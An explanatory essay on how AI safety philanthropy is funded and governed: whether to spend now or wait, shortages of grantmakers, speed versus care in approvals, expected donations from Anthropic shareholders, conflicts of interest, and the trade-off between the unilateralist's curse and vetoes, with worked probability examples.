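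In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for early work because nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on it than if it arrives late, so each contribution matters more. Donors may therefore be giving too little attention to the possibility that AI comes soon, even if they are right to think it unlikely.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives in two years, after the world has spent a total of $10 billion on safety, and an 80 percent chance that it arrives in ten years, after $100 billion. By the logarithmic rule, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in the first case. If it is worth 1 there and 0.1 in the second case, a dollar spent now is worth

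0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

A dollar saved for the second case is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, so it would have to become 3.5 times as effective to justify saving it. Eight years of interest at 7 percent would increase it by about 70 percent, so better knowledge and cheaper labour would have to double its effect.

The answer depends heavily on the chance that AI arrives soon. If that chance is 5 percent instead of 20, a saved dollar needs to do only about 1.5 times as much as a dollar spent now, and interest alone is enough to make up the difference. The answer also depends on how long today's work stays useful. If work done now would be useless in ten years, the threshold in the 20 percent case falls from 3.5 times to 2.5.

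### Spending now or waiting for AI labour

The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within the next few years, partly because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI that can write software on its own, and the leading companies' revenue growth. But the grantmaking head also thinks most of the foundation's work would be worth doing even if such AI took much longer to arrive.

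The foundation's other reason resembles Ord's point about growth. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving thinks money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. It also expects new donors to arrive, and wants organisations to be big enough by then to use the new money well.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a similar argument by Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens. If a lot of money will reach your favourite charities next year, your donation does more good this year, while they are still short of money. The benefit may be small if the new donors would have paid for the same project anyway, because your donation then only starts it a year earlier.

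The case for waiting is that later donors will know more. They will have seen which methods work on more capable systems and how governments respond to accidents, and they may be able to buy AI labour that does far more research per dollar. Waiting also lets donors change course before they fund a harmful project, which they couldn't undo.

Cheap AI labour is a weaker reason to wait than it seems, because everyone else can buy it too, which makes further research less valuable. Suppose the field has done $10 billion worth of research and spends another $10 billion once AI lets each dollar buy ten times as much. It will then have done the equivalent of $110 billion worth. The next dollar buys ten times as much research as it would have without AI, but by the logarithmic rule it does less than twice as much good. There may also be little time between AI becoming good enough to do the research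 and becoming dangerous.

Money that donors hold back or only promise can also disappear. Charities that had counted on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation lost them when FTX collapsed in 2022.

The case for waiting is strongest for computing power and routine experiments, because they are the easiest things to buy later. Trusted organisations and relationships with officials in other countries take years to build, so a donor could pay for those now and keep some money for computing power.

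### The shortage of grantmakers

Donors who want to spend now often can't find anyone to judge the projects. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had only three people investigating grants in late 2025, and each handled roughly $50 million that year. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

Manifund has estimated how many staff each funder has working on AI safety, including part of its support staff. Dividing each funder's expected giving in 2026 by its staff gives:

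| Funder | Staff working on AI safety | Expected giving per person, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 3 | $83M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | $40M |
| Coefficient Giving | 75 | $13M |
| Longview Philanthropy | 18 | $11M |
| Macroscopic | 11 | $9M |
| Astralis Foundation | 12 | $8M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 10 | $6M |

The OpenAI Foundation's figure for funding per staff member may be too high, because it has named only three people who work on AI resilience. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's real figure is lower because it also relies on 12 part-time evaluators. Only 43 of Coefficient Giving's 75 people work directly on AI grants, which comes to about $23 million each. The foundation expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year.

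When Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in size, its grants roughly tripled too, and the team thought each dollar did about as much good as before. This is the best evidence that a shortage of staff had been limiting grants, because if good projects had been scarce, the extra grants should have been worse. But the team was judging its own choices, and most of the results aren't in yet.

Grantmaking also takes more time per dollar than it used to. Coefficient Giving increasingly decides which organisations should exist and then looks for founders, which takes far more time than choosing among applications. The foundation can't solve this by hiring many graduates at once, because new staff need experienced managers.

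Some people doubt that the shortage is as bad as funders say. One critic, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five well-known organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some organisations want money from other sources, some could use more but not as well as the alternatives could, and others are waiting for someone with time to look at them. Coefficient Giving said in September that it was hiring aggressively, but according to Manifund it had no open positions by mid-October.

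### The risks of faster approval

One solution is to spend less time on each grant. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. It approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

Suppose one in five proposals would do harm. Careful grantmakers review 50 proposals a year and catch 90 percent of the harmful ones, so they fund 40 good projects and one harmful one. If they work twice as fast but catch only 70 percent, they fund 80 good projects and six harmful ones. The faster method is better unless a harmful project does more than eight times as much harm as a good project does good.

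Eight times is a comfortable margin for most grants, because when they fail, the result is usually a disappointing paper or a training course that few people finish. It is much less comfortable for a grant that might help start another frontier developer or damage negotiations with China. A funder that can identify these riskier grants at the start could take more time over them and approve the rest quickly.

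A grant process can be slow without being careful. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round complains that decisions came five months after the deadline. The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the work took much longer. The evaluator read no application in full, and says that colleagues often relied on AI summaries and that many lacked information professional grantmakers have. The evaluator still thought the fund probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same money.

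The fund's staff replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals. They added that a faster programme had approved more than $8 million in April and May. That programme lets about 40 people approve grants from their own budgets. But money that goes out quickly is hard to get back. Manifund reports that in October the fund withdrew its recommendation for a researcher because of his public statements, after he had already received a grant through the faster programme.

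### Money from Anthropic

The shortage of grantmakers could soon get much worse. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and the company, its staff and its founders have promised to give away a large part of their own. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the promises, which at that price are worth about $248 billion:

| Source of the money | Value at $83 a share | Main restrictions |
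|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company owns the fund and has set no timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20 billion | Most holders have to wait up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match of staff pledges | $46 billion | Depends on what staff have pledged |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding, and founders have to wait up to 365 days |

The two staff figures are press estimates. All the values change with the share price, which rose above $111 and fell below $88 within the first three days of trading.

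Anthropic has already put 5 percent of its shares into the fund. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers whom AI has harmed. It can't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving anywhere. The company intends to keep its own safety research inside the business, so the fund may do little for AI safety outside the company.

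Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give, and one for each that newer employees give. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, they may put them into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but don't have to pay any out each year.

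Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, but the company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They haven't settled when they will give or to whom. They also won't lose much influence by giving. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, found that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how to cast a controlling vote.

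Much of this money will go to other causes. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, describes global poverty and animal welfare charities preparing for it, and at least one founder plans to donate to a US government savings programme for children. But even if only 1 percent of the staff pledges and the company's match went to AI safety each year, that would be about $660 million a year. At Coefficient Giving's $13 million per person, donors would need about 50 more people to handle it.

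### Whether these donors will pay for criticism

The other worry is that people who own shares in an AI company won't support work that could hurt it. Transformer quotes a forum comment predicting that they will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". On this view, groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to stop the development of more powerful AI, would receive little, while organisations whose work makes Anthropic look responsible could receive a lot. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues more broadly that the whole movement has grown too close to AI companies.

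Pledging the shares to charity doesn't remove the incentive. Until someone sells them, a law that lowers Anthropic's share price also lowers the amount its staff can give away. Donors could reduce the conflict by selling early and holding the money in something else.

Shared beliefs may matter more than money. Someone who joined Anthropic because they think a careful company should build powerful AI will probably favour research that helps companies do so safely, even if they own no shares. Many people at the non-profits that assess the company think in much the same way, so a large increase in donations could strengthen a single view of the problem.

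So far the charge is mostly a prediction, because most of the shares can't be sold yet. Jaan Tallinn is an important counterexample, since he led Anthropic's first investment round and now funds work to restrict AI. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. But a company can support rules it can accept and still oppose a halt, so the donation is weak evidence of whether its staff would fund MIRI.

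Some funders and charities have tried to protect their independence:

- Coefficient Giving now invests in some AI and biosecurity companies. By default, according to Manifund, it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work may affect.
- Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, but they haven't disclosed which one.
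- The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and none of its dozen or more donors dominates.
- METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has turned down other donations as well.

Other organisations are less strict. Transformer found that Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from the companies' staff. (Transformer has an interest in the subject too. Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and its publisher refuses donations from staff at frontier developers.)

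Refusing the money has a downside, particularly for a small group with few other donors. It makes most sense for organisations that inspect or report on AI companies, because their work is of little use if nobody trusts it. A university course on the mathematics of alignment has less to lose by accepting. Donors can also pool their money. Lightcone Commons lets several funders use the same evaluators and split the cost of a project, but each funder keeps full control of its own giving, so a donor can still avoid funding critics.

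### The unilateralist's curse

More donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. They would also make it easier for a harmful project to find money, since it needs only one funder to say yes.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They imagined a group of people who all want to do good and can each take the same action without the others' consent. Each person estimates whether the action would help, and some make mistakes. If everyone follows their own judgment, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, so the group acts too often. In 2023, for example, Zvi Mowshowitz begged Elon Musk not to start another AI company, but Musk didn't need his agreement.

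Suppose that 13 funders, as many as Manifund lists, each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is

1 − 0.9¹³ = 75 percent.

With 50 independent donors, the chance that at least one would make the mistake would be more than 99 percent. Real funders talk to one another, read the same research and sometimes spend the same person's money, so their mistakes overlap. If the 13 donors formed four groups that each shared a single judgment, the chance would be 34 percent. Funders who think alike are therefore less likely to pay for an unusual mistake, but more likely to overlook the same good project.

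Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested three remedies. People can discuss the action and share what they know, defer to the group's decision, or consider what it means if nobody else wants to act.

The last of these can greatly change a decision. Suppose half of all disputed projects are harmful and each funder judges nine out of ten correctly. If one funder likes a project, the chance that it is harmful is 10 percent. If a second funder has independently judged it harmful, the chance rises to 50 percent, and if a third has too, it rises to 90 percent. But this calculation applies only to refusals based on harm. A funder who turned the project down for lack of time has given no evidence about whether it is harmful, so funders need to share their reasons as well as their decisions.

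### The advisory panel and the cost of vetoes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried a formal version of this in 2026. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund's grant process, can refuse to handle a grant, usually because it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. It asked nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 disputed proposals (*SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, 2026). Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and could add comments.

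The panel can't approve or block anything, and the company doesn't have to follow its advice. Early messages to the fund's evaluators wrongly described the panel as able to veto grants, and the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. The company usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the funders see what each organisation wrote.

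This secrecy helps members speak freely, but it makes conflicts of interest hard for others to spot. The company chose organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, especially ones active in the areas the grants would support. These organisations know the subject well but may be judging their competitors. Only four have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

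The company still has a veto, and used it. Ashkie acknowledged that the company didn't facilitate some applications that evaluators had recommended, and that the 2026 process caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

A veto creates the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic person now decides. Suppose each of the 13 funders also has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one. The table shows how different rules would work if every funder reviewed every project independently:

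| Rule | Chance of funding a harmful project | Chance of funding a good project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can approve | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Two funders have to approve | 38% | Nearly 100% |
| A majority has to approve | 0.01% | Nearly 100% |
| Any one funder can veto | Nearly 0% | 25% |

Vetoes would stop three-quarters of the good projects. Controversial ones would probably be blocked most often. Survival and Flourishing Corp doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse", a standard that is far more likely to exclude a protest campaign than a paper on interpretability. Harmful projects that go ahead are also easier to notice than good ones that never start, so people with vetoes may not learn that they use them too often.

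A majority vote looks almost perfect in the table, but it would require 13 investigations of every proposal, and the field doesn't have enough people to investigate each proposal once. Funders could instead require a second approval only when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. The 2026 panel reviewed about a sixth of the fund's proposals, which is a more realistic amount of extra work.
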